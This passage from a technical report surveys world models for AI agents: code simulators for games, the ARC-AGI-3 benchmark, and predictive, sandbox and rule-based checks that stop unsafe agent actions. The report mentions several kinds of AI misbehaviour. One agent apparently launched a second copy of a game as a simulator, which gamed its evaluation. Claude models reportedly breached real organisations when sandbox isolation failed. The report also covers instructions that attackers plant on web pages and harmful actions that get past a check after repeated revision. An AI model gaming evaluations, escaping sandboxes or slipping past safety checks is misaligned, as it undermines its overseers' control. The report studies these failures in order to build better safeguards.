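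More attempts bring diminishing returns. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that best-of-N with a learned judge typically stops improving after several hundred samples, as one would expect if the judge's errors limit how much extra samples can help.

Voting also works only if different attempts can arrive at the same answer. A program can tally the answers from 64 attempts at an AIME problem because each answer is a whole number. Drafts of an email to the traveller's client would all be worded differently, and even if most of them proposed Thursday, the client might not be free that day.

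## World models written as programs

A language model can also write a simulator instead of acting as one. In WebDreamer, every predicted outcome requires a new call to a language model, and two calls may give different answers. A program that encodes the rules of a domain takes very little compute to run and can return the same result every time, so an ordinary search algorithm such as MCTS can run thousands of simulations on it. The language model writes the program, tests compare the program's predictions with recorded experience, and the language model fixes any errors the tests reveal.

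A code world model is a program that predicts the effects of actions. Meta's CWM, released in 2025, has a similar name but is a language model trained to predict what code does when it runs, such as how each line changes the variables.

### A door and a key

Suppose an agent has to leave a room through a locked door, and the key lies in a corner. The agent has recorded a few dozen random steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. The loop then runs as follows:

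1. The language model writes a first version of the rules. In it, the door opens whenever the agent stands next to it and chooses "open".
2. A test program runs every recorded step through these rules. At step 17 the agent stood next to the door without the key and chose "open", and the door stayed shut. The rules predict an open door, so this test fails.
3. The language model receives the code and the failed test, and adds a condition:

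```
if action == "open" and next_to_door and has_key:
    door = "open"
```

4. The tests run again, and all of them pass.
5. A planner searches the program for a way out. It finds one: fetch the key, walk to the door, open it and leave.
6. The agent carries out the plan and compares each result with the prediction. Any mismatch becomes a new test, and the loop returns to step 3.

More than one repair fits the failure at step 17, since a rule that the door never opens would pass the same tests as a rule that it needs a key. The language model picks the key rule based on its prior knowledge of keys, so a single failure can be enough. In a game where the key is a decoy, the same knowledge would lead to the wrong rule, and only carrying out the plan would reveal the error.

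### Ten games with written rules

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applied this loop to ten two-player games. Five of them, including Connect Four and backgammon, had no hidden information, and the other five, including poker, did. The researchers invented four of the games so that they could not have appeared in the language model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the written rules and five recorded matches played with random moves. It then wrote Python functions for the next state, the legal moves, chance events, rewards and what each player can see.

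The system kept several versions of each program in a tree. It tended to repair versions that passed many tests or had received few repairs, so it could abandon a version that repairs were not improving. An MCTS planner then used the finished program to run 1,000 simulations before each move. To score a leaf, the planner played ten random continuations or used a value function that Gemini had also written as code. The recordings don't include the correct value of a position, so the researchers generated several value functions and chose one by tournament.

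Hidden information requires one more function. A poker player can't search from the current state without knowing the opponent's cards. Gemini wrote a function that takes what the player has seen and proposes a complete history, including the deal, that could have led to it. A test replays this history in the program and checks that it produces the same observations. Passing the test shows that the proposed cards are possible, but not how likely they are.

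The table shows the share of tests the programs passed on new games and how many calls to Gemini it took to write the programs.

| Game | Rules | Hidden history | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker (a small poker game) | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

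Gin rummy has a scoring phase with several steps, and Gemini never got it right within the limit of 500 calls. These figures also depend on recordings that reveal the hidden cards afterwards. Without that information, the Bargaining function still passed every test on the recorded games but only 67% of tests on new ones, and the gin rummy function passed about 10%.

The planner beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of war. The gin rummy result is weak evidence of the planner's skill, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time. In the five games without hidden information, the planner did about as well as one that searched the real game code, so errors in the written programs did little harm there. But Gemini had the full rules of every game, so it mostly had to translate them into code.

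### Rules missing from the record

A program can pass every test and still be wrong about something important. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a small war game in which the side with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without the rule correctly predicted over 98% of the states in its own searches. But the planner that used this program scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, while a planner that also had the full rules scored 49.5%.

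If random play triggers a rule with probability r per game, and the tests come from N random games, the expected harm from a missing rule is

harm = loss in play × (1 − r)ᴺ

The second factor is the probability that none of the N games shows the rule. For this game, with r = 0.025 and a loss of 9.1 percentage points, the formula gives:

| Recorded games | Chance that none shows the rule | Expected loss |
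|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 8.0 points |
| 50 | 28% | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 8% | 0.7 points |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.06 points |

Lehrach and colleagues used recordings of five games, which would usually not show such a rule. This does little harm if the written instructions mention the rule, but if they don't, more recordings may not help. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, GPT-5 family models correctly encoded the rules they were given but never inferred the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it.

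Recordings of skilled play make better tests than random moves and can at least expose the gap, because skilled play reaches the situations that matter for the search. In another game, built to have this weakness, a wrong function for hidden states passed all 8,156 checks from random play, but the agent using it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent planner made four checks fail.

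### Learning rules by acting

An agent that isn't given the rules of its environment has to gather informative experience itself. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, writes a Python model of its environment and revises the model whenever it doesn't match what the agent has seen. WorldCoder also prefers optimistic programs, meaning those in which some plan reaches the goal. For example, if the goal is behind a door, it would prefer a rule that a key opens the door to a rule that the door never opens. If the plan works, the task is done, and if it fails, the failure shows which rule to change.

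WALL-E, a 2024 system by Siyu Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model as its world model and learns rules only to correct that model's mistakes. It compares predicted outcomes with real ones, has a language model propose rules that would have prevented the errors, and turns those rules into code. In the video game Minecraft, which it was tested in, a rule might be that mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. The agent can then reject a plan that breaks the rule, even if the language model predicted success. This needs much less code than a complete simulator, but where no rule applies, the prediction is still the language model's guess.

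WorldCoder must be given the scene as a list of objects. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extended it to games where the agent sees only coloured cells and must work out what the objects are. The agent counts how often each action has had each effect on each type of object, and tries the combinations whose effects are least certain. Without these counts, it sometimes repeated familiar actions and never discovered a mechanism it needed.

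### GATS and tasks with known effects

Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, combine exact rules and guesses in one world model with three layers:

- Exact rules state what must be true before an action and what it changes. Their predictions have a confidence p of 1.
- For actions without such rules, the model predicts the effect it has seen most often in past logs. Confidence rises with each observation and reaches 1 after ten.
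- For anything else, a language model predicts the outcome, with a confidence of 0.5, and the system stores the answer for reuse.

The tree search in GATS scores a predicted state s′ as p × V(s′) − λ(1 − p), so it avoids actions with uncertain effects. V is higher when fewer steps remain to the goal. GATS solved all 100 planning tasks. LATS, a tree search that relies on a language model throughout, solved 92%, and ReAct, which acts step by step without search, solved 64%. GATS made no language model calls while planning, whereas LATS made about 37 per task.

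These results are weak evidence about open-ended domains, because Williams and Nowicki wrote the tasks themselves and gave GATS the exact effects of every action. The first layer answered every query, so the main results don't measure how well the language model layer works. LATS had to work out the effects with Llama 3.2, and Williams and Nowicki acknowledge that this difference favours GATS.

The tree search may have added little. To compute V, GATS uses the exact rules to find the shortest path to the goal, so it only has to try each available action once and pick the best. A greedy method that used the same information also solved 100% of the tasks. GATS also scored 100% on a further set of tasks, some of which were labeled "web navigation". These were lists of named steps, such as logging in and paying, and involved no website.

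For open-ended domains, Williams and Nowicki project that the language model would have to predict about 10% of outcomes, but they did not measure this. If each step independently had a 10% chance of needing a prediction, about 65% of ten-step plans would contain at least one. They leave tests on real programming interfaces, where the agent knows only some of the rules, to future work. So far, GATS shows that search works well when someone has already written down what every action does.

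### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test because its games come without stated rules or goals. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and must learn by acting what its actions do and how to win. It scores higher by completing levels in few actions compared with human players, so an agent that can test plans in its own program has an advantage.

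Several systems plan this way. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write a Python model of each game. Rodionov instructed the agent to replay all recorded observations after every change and to plan in the model. A helper program carried out the plan and stopped at the first wrong prediction. With GPT-5.5, the system solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%. In one game it used 1,586 actions without completing a level. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong model early and keeps refining it instead of considering others.

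In an earlier test set-up, one agent appears to have started a second copy of a game and tried actions there, which would have given it an exact simulator. Rodionov made this impossible and discarded the results from that set-up.

A second study by Rodionov (2026), *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much the program contributes. One version of the agent had to keep only a written description of the game, though it could still run short pieces of code. The other versions added, in turn, requirements to maintain a program, simplify it regularly, and check it against all past observations. Each score comes from one run through the 25 games.

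| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program, without the other steps, had mixed effects. It raised the score by 4 points with GPT-5.4 at extra high effort, made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 at high effort, and lowered the score by 3 to 8 points with GPT-5.5. The checked version scored highest every time, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as the description-only version. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both versions completed all 183 levels, and the checked version scored 98.8 against 96.0. The public games came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6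 Sol, so these models may have seen material about the games in training.

Other program-writing agents also did well on the public games. OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4% and solved 20 games, and removing its guided exploration lowered the score by 20 points. *Twin* (2026) reports that its agent, which builds a "digital twin" of each game, solved 23 games and scored 93.3. Unlike the models in Aguilar Martín's experiments, these agents can infer rules that nobody gave them. One likely reason is that they run their own experiments and often work for hours, whereas his models had at most five rounds of repair in most experiments.

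Stronger models may write such programs without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote game models, search algorithms and planners when it could run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. But ARC Prize gives no score for this set-up. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on games outside the public set in two other set-ups, where it relied on notes or on reasoning kept from earlier steps. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't show that a system needs a program to plan.

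### Exact rules and their limits

A correct program, like the rules of Go, lets a search look far ahead without accumulating errors. But a wrong rule is wrong in every branch that uses it, so averaging over branches can't cancel the error. A person can read the rule, though, and a programmer or a language model can change that one line, whereas nobody can find where MuZero's network stores a particular rule, such as one about doors. People can also prove properties of an explicit program.

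Reading the code doesn't reveal rules the agent hasn't encountered. If the agent with the key later comes to a second door, its program predicts that the same key will open it, because the record contains only one door. Courtis and colleagues note that a program that matches past observations may still be wrong about objects the agent has never visited. They tested only games without chance or continuous motion.

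Images are a further obstacle because a camera image of a cup, unlike a grid of coloured cells, has no clean description that a program can read exactly. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with free text or visual interfaces to future work.

For the flight-booking agent, a program could encode the airline's published fare rules, including the $60 cancellation fee. A planner could then confirm that buying the Thursday ticket before cancelling the Tuesday one leaves the traveller with a valid ticket throughout. But the fare rules don't determine whether another customer will take the last seat or whether the client will agree to meet on Thursday.

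## Predicting an action's consequences before it runs

Agents in the earlier sections used predictions to find the action that best served their task, but a system can also use them to stop a harmful action. A pre-execution check is a test that a proposed action must pass before the agent carries it out. It can prevent mistakes that no later step could repair, such as emailing the traveller's client the wrong date.

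Many checks look only at the current situation and the proposed action. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls these reactive guardrails and describes a case they would probably miss. An agent that has to get a Python project running changes the system's version of Python instead of setting up a separate one for the project. This solves the immediate problem and looks harmless, but other parts of the operating system depend on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system. A check has to predict the action's consequences to catch this.

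### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred is a predictive check for agents that operate a computer or a web browser. It uses a language model as its world model. Before the task starts, a language model extracts rules from written safety documents and merges the duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. The check then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
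2. The world model receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps.
3. It writes two predictions. The short-term one describes what will change on the screen. The long-term one describes how the action affects the rest of the task, for example whether it creates an obstacle that the agent can't remove later.
4. It compares these predictions with the rules and lists the ones that the action would break. A fixed function turns the list into a risk score.
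5. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the world model explains the problem and suggests alternatives, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else. The number of attempts is limited.

Suppose the flight-booking agent is about to cancel the Tuesday ticket before buying the Thursday one, and the traveller's company forbids leaving staff without a valid ticket. The short-term prediction is a cancellation notice. The long-term prediction might be that the Thursday flight could sell out before the agent books it, which would leave the traveller without a ticket and break the rule. The agent would then receive advice to buy the Thursday ticket first.

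SafePred can score several candidate actions at once, but in the experiments the agent proposed only one at a time. SafePred therefore worked more like a verifier that returns bad proposals with comments than like a search.

SafePred's world model predicts an action's long-term effect in general terms, directly from the current step, rather than predicting a long sequence of future screens. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because errors compound over a long rollout, and because a rollout of limited length may end before a risk appears. For example, an attacker's message could be on a page that the agent opens much later. The approach also takes less computation, but its warnings rest on the language model's general knowledge, and there is no predicted sequence of events to check for mistakes.

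### Results on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm tasks take place in ordinary desktop programs, and the danger comes either from malicious instructions in the agent's surroundings or from the agent's own mistakes. In WASP, attackers have planted instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages that the agent must use. The agent was GPT-4o, and SafePred's world model was Qwen3-Max. "Compliance" is the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the safety rules.

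| Safeguard | OS-Harm compliance | OS-Harm success | WASP compliance | WASP success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Written rules shown to the agent | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard, a reactive check | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred also raised task success, which is unusual for a safeguard. Its feedback covers ordinary mistakes as well as dangers. In one case, it detected that the agent was repeating an action that changed nothing and prompted it to try something else. Some of the improvement may come from a second model's advice rather than from predicting harm. HarmonyGuard used the same model and also gave feedback, so the choice of model doesn't explain SafePred's lead over it.

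There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The unguarded agent complied on 41 of these (93.2%) and SafePred on all 44, a gain of three tasks. The paper reports a 35.0% success rate for SafePred on the long-term tasks, identical to its rate on OS-Harm as a whole, but the paper's other figures imply 11 successes out of 44 (25%), compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

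An agent can also comply by failing to complete its tasks. With general safety instructions, GPT-4o complied on all 44 long-term tasks but succeeded on only one (2.3%).

Chen and colleagues also made a smaller world model, SafePred-8B, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 1,500 responses that larger models had produced on OS-Harm. With SafePred-8B, the agent reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm. Because the model was trained and tested on the same benchmark, this score doesn't show how well it would do on new tasks. The gain from training was also small, since the open models without this fine-tuning scored between 92% and 94%.

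SafePred nearly doubled token use per OS-Harm task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and tasks took about three times as long. HarmonyGuard was equally slow but used about 159,000 tokens per task.

### Checks trained to forecast harm

SafePred mostly relies on what a general language model already knows. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, instead train a model to forecast how an agent's run will continue and then to judge whether it is safe. They simulated agent runs and cut them off at important decisions, which gave about 75,000 examples. During training, the model writes several forecasts for each example and several judgements based on each forecast. A forecast earns the reward

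½ × similarity to the real continuation + ½ × average score of the judgements based on it

A forecast can match the real continuation in most respects and still omit the one event that matters for safety. The second term makes the model include such events.

Across four benchmarks, the average share of attacks or unsafe runs that succeeded fell from 39.7% without a guard to 7.1%. Further tests on three of the benchmarks show how much the forecasts contributed:

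| Version of the guard | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Trained without forecasting | 14.9% |
| Trained with forecasting, but judging without a forecast | 12.3% |
| Full version | 7.2% |
| Given a summary of what really happened next | 5.2% |

The second row may understate how well the guard could do without forecasts, because the guard had learned to judge with them. The first row avoids this problem, and the guard did even worse there. The last row suggests that better forecasts would help a little more, but that some failures have other causes.

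The balance between safety and usefulness depends heavily on the reward. When Xiong and colleagues raised the weight of the second term from 0.5 to 0.75, average attack success fell to 3.4%. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that also includes harmless tasks, the agent's success on those tasks also fell, from 68.0% to 46.4%.

A check can also intervene before the agent chooses a tool. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places its check on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. When the agent requests a tool call, the check predicts the state that would follow and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. It also predicts which tools would be dangerous in that state and removes them from the next list the agent receives. For example, an agent with administrator access would no longer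 find a tool for switching off the firewall and might open a single port instead.

On ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in simulated environments, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its usefulness score from 0.25 to 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but its usefulness score fell more than GPT-4o's, from 0.54 to 0.42. Wang and colleagues used tools from ToolEmu to build SafeMCP's training data, so it may do less well with tools that were not in that data. They list transfer to new domains as an open problem.

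### Optional and enforced predictions

These studies mostly compare complete systems. A predictive check can make an agent safer because its forecasts are right, because it can veto actions, or just because the agent has to reconsider. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate these effects. They ran four agents in three ways:

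- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own judgement.
- With optional prediction, the agent can ask a world model about an action but may ignore the answer.
- With enforced prediction, a world model checks the proposed actions before execution. A gate blocks those that look too risky, and the agent has to revise them.

The world model made predictions the same way SafePred's did, and the same language model normally served as both agent and world model. The digital workflows came from HarnessAudit, which limits the tools an agent may use, the data it may open and the information it may pass on. The household tasks came from the simulation IS-Bench.

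The safety score for digital workflows runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation. For household tasks, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and was confirmed to have done so safely.

| Agent | Digital: none | Digital: optional | Digital: enforced | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
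| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

In digital workflows, enforcement raised all four agents' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Task completion hardly changed for Gemini and Qwen but fell by 4.7 points for GPT-5.6-Terra and 8.4 for GLM. In household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited, and GLM's rate of safe success fell by 7.1 points.

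One household run shows how a veto can fail to produce a safe result. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a power strip. The check blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't support switching off that strip, so the agent proposed pouring again. The danger was the same, and the world model's output included the fact that the strip was still live, but this time the risk score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

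Enforcing prediction also used more tokens. In digital workflows, the average task took about 135,000 tokens without prediction, 288,000 with optional prediction and 850,000 with enforced prediction, or 6.3 times as many as without prediction. In household tasks, enforcement took 3.2 times as many.

Letting the agents choose whether to request a prediction from the world model had no consistent effect. They consulted it in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows, depending on the agent, and in at most 16% of the household tasks. After consulting it in a digital workflow, they changed their next action about nine times out of ten. But the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20%, and it was zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

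Agents also treated a favourable forecast as permission. In one workflow, an agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model because filing would be irreversible. The world model predicted no violation, and the agent filed the report. The benchmark then recorded a breach of a rule about access to other cases.

Changing the predictor did not remove these problems. Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and tried Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as world models. Enforced prediction raised the safety score by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek, less than the 8.3 points when Qwen predicted for itself. Optional prediction lowered the score with both world models.

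### Missed risks at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately on recorded runs. Seven models were each given what had happened up to some point in a run, along with a proposed action, and had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The tests covered predictions up to six actions ahead in digital workflows and three in household tasks.

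The most important measure for a safety check is recall, the share of risky actions that it flags. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be high even when recall is low. If 5 actions out of 100 are risky, a predictor that never flags anything is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

Zhao and colleagues found that, for several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed about the same. They show the drop in graphs but don't give exact figures. However, Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed fairly stable when it predicted a later risk directly, and some curves for household tasks rose again at the last step. For several models, a combined measure that penalises missed risks, false alarms and warnings that name the wrong rule also dropped after the first action.

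However, the test is stricter than a check requires. Suppose an agent inspects a report, drafts a summary and then publishes the summary with personal data that the rules forbid. If a predictor expects the publication one action too late, the test counts two errors, a missed risk and a false alarm, even though the predictor correctly predicted the harm. The check also doesn't need to block the inspection, because it can still stop the publication when the agent proposes it.

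A check needs to look several steps ahead only when the present action makes later harm hard to avoid, as changing the computer's Python version does, or when the harmful step will look safe by the time it comes. Zhao and colleagues did not measure recall separately for these cases. The poor long-range recall is most worrying in these cases, because a check made just before the harm would come too late.

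### Corrupted and inverted predictions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of a prediction by altering it before it reached the agent. They deleted the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with empty phrases of the same length or with unrelated sentences. They also reversed the whole prediction, so that risky actions appeared safe and vice versa. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B in digital workflows.

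| Prediction | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal, enforced | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation, enforced | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed, enforced | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The safety gain remained even when the explanation was nonsense. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a safety gain need not come from faithful use of the prediction. However, the first four alterations left the world model's "risky" or "not risky" label unchanged, and the gate uses that label, so it still blocked actions originally predicted to be risky. For this agent, blocking those actions seems to have provided the safety, while a useful explanation mainly helped it find another way to finish the task.

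GLM-5.3-Flash also became safer and completed less when its explanation was missing, unrelated or damaged. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the same three changes lowered both safety and completion compared with normal predictions, so Gemini's safety appears to have depended on the explanation.

Reversing the predictions makes the gate allow actions originally predicted to be harmful and block those predicted to be safe. Qwen got its highest safety score this way, probably because most actions in a normal workflow are harmless, so the gate blocked almost everything, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. With reversed predictions, Gemini got a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of only 4.7. A safety score that only counts violations can't distinguish a good check from one that blocks almost everything, so a high score is meaningful only if the agent still completes its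 work.

### Agents with an exact copy of the environment

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would use perfect predictions well. They gave agents a copy of the environment, which counts as a simulator in this report's terms, instead of a learned world model. The agent could try an action in the copy, see exactly what would happen, and then decide what to do in the original.

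The study covered nine models that understand images and four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding the way through a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The table shows average success rates with and without optional access to the copy.

| Model | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% |
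| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and only slightly on average. GPT-5 gained most on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%, and in Sokoban, from 6% to 14%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to try actions in the copy first, average performance fell further on every task.

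Some models used the copy far more than others, from 6.6% of tasks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 99.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. Agents that used it more also tended to fail more, but this doesn't show that the extra trials did harm, since an agent that is already struggling will probably ask for more of them. In many failed runs, the agent repeatedly simulated and replanned without making progress. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured instead of comparing it with others.

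Because the copy was exact, errors in a world model can't explain these results. The agents failed to decide what to simulate, misread the outcome, or didn't use it to choose a better action. The test therefore complements Zhao and colleagues' experiments, in which a bad result could come from a wrong forecast or from poor use of a correct one.

The step limit could also explain some of the loss. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up one of a limited number of steps, just as a real one does, so an agent that simulates a lot may run out of steps before it reaches the goal. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study measured task success rather than safety.

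AlphaZero doesn't have to decide which moves to simulate or how to use the results, because a fixed algorithm determines both. The language model in Qian and colleagues' study had to make these decisions itself. A program can do part of this work, as in Chae and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o chose better actions when it saw the actual page each one led to. An automatic check of every consequential action also runs without the agent having to request it.

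### Trying an action in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a computer environment in which an agent can try an action without real effects. To check an action before it runs, a program copies the current state, runs the action in the copy, and examines the result for violations. It allows the action in the real environment only if it finds none. Because the program examines the actual next state, it doesn't have to predict whether a command will delete a file.

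Zhao and colleagues replaced the learned predictions in their enforced setting with such trials. The table compares the two in digital workflows.

| Agent | Safety: prediction | Safety: sandbox | Completion: prediction | Completion: sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

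Only Gemini clearly benefited from the sandbox. Some violations remained with all three agents, even though the check had access to the actual effects of the tested actions.

A sandbox trial can miss an action's harmful consequences, partly because it includes only that action. If an agent changes the computer's Python version in a sandbox, its project runs, and the trial ends before another program needs the old version. A longer trial could start those other programs and run their tests, but only if someone thinks to include them. A trial also reveals a violation only if a safety check tests for it. An action that accesses another customer's records will pass if no check tests for such access, even if the sandbox reproduces the action perfectly.

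The copy also has to include everything the action affects. A program can copy a folder of code or the flight-booking agent's browser, but it can't copy the airline's server. Pressing "Buy" in the copied browser would either buy a real ticket or reach a stand-in for the airline that someone has written, which is again a world model. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

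### Rare harm and false alarms

The benchmarks for these checks contain a much higher share of dangerous cases than ordinary work does. In WASP, for example, every task includes an attack. In normal use, most of an agent's actions are harmless, so an alarm is more likely to be false.

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a check blocks 95% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

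| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 blocked actions, about 2%, are harmful. The check still prevents 95 of the 100 harmful actions, but a person reviewing the blocked actions would look at more than 50 for each harmful one and might soon approve them without reading them.

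The 5% false alarm rate is realistic. When Chen and colleagues had several checks label individual actions in recorded WASP runs, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones, while a reactive check, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, flagged 2.5%. SafePred's overall accuracy was slightly higher, 90.6% against 89.4%. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the blocks in the example above to be right.

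False alarms from the check add up over a task. If each harmless step has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, an agent that takes 50 such steps has a 92% chance of at least one. This matters little if the agent can just propose another action after a block, but it makes the check unusable if every block ends the task or calls a person.

A check can block far fewer harmless actions if it examines only actions that are hard to undo. Suppose 1 action in 50 is hard to undo, and all the harmful actions are among these. The check then examines 2,000 of the 100,000 actions. It blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones, so half of the actions it blocks are harmful. It also makes only a fiftieth as many predictions. The agent can carry out the other actions and reverse them if necessary. This depends on reliably recognising which actions are hard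 to undo. The tree search agent WebOperator tried to do so with simple rules, but still flagged many harmless actions.

Another option is to send blocked actions to a second check. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 90 of the 95 harmful actions and 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones, so about 27% of the remaining blocks are correct. But it releases about five harmful actions that the first check had caught. Two checks built on the same language model would probably share many errors, so the second would add little.

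Revision also creates a risk, because each new variant of a harmful action gives the check another chance to miss it. If the check misses 5% of harmful proposals independently each time, the probability that at least one of ten variants gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This can happen without the agent intending it. In the kettle example, the agent merely proposed pouring again after the advised precaution had failed, and the second score was low enough to pass. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk, as would a rule that keeps an action blocked until the agent has removed the danger that caused the block.

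## Rules and proofs as checks on proposed actions

A learned check may block an action and then pass a nearly identical one, as in the kettle example. A check based on an explicit rule always gives the same answer to the same input, and a person can read the rule. Sometimes a program can prove that an agent subject to the check will never break the rule. The proof holds only if its model of what the agent's actions can do is right.

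### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a program called a shield between a learning agent and its environment. The designer supplies a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the environment might do that is relevant to the rule.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. A program computes the shield before the agent starts:

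1. It combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment, which may respond in any way the model allows. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
2. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost.
3. It also marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a lost state, whatever the agent does. It repeats this step until it finds no more such states.
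4. The states that remain form the winning region. While the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if every possible response keeps the agent inside this region.

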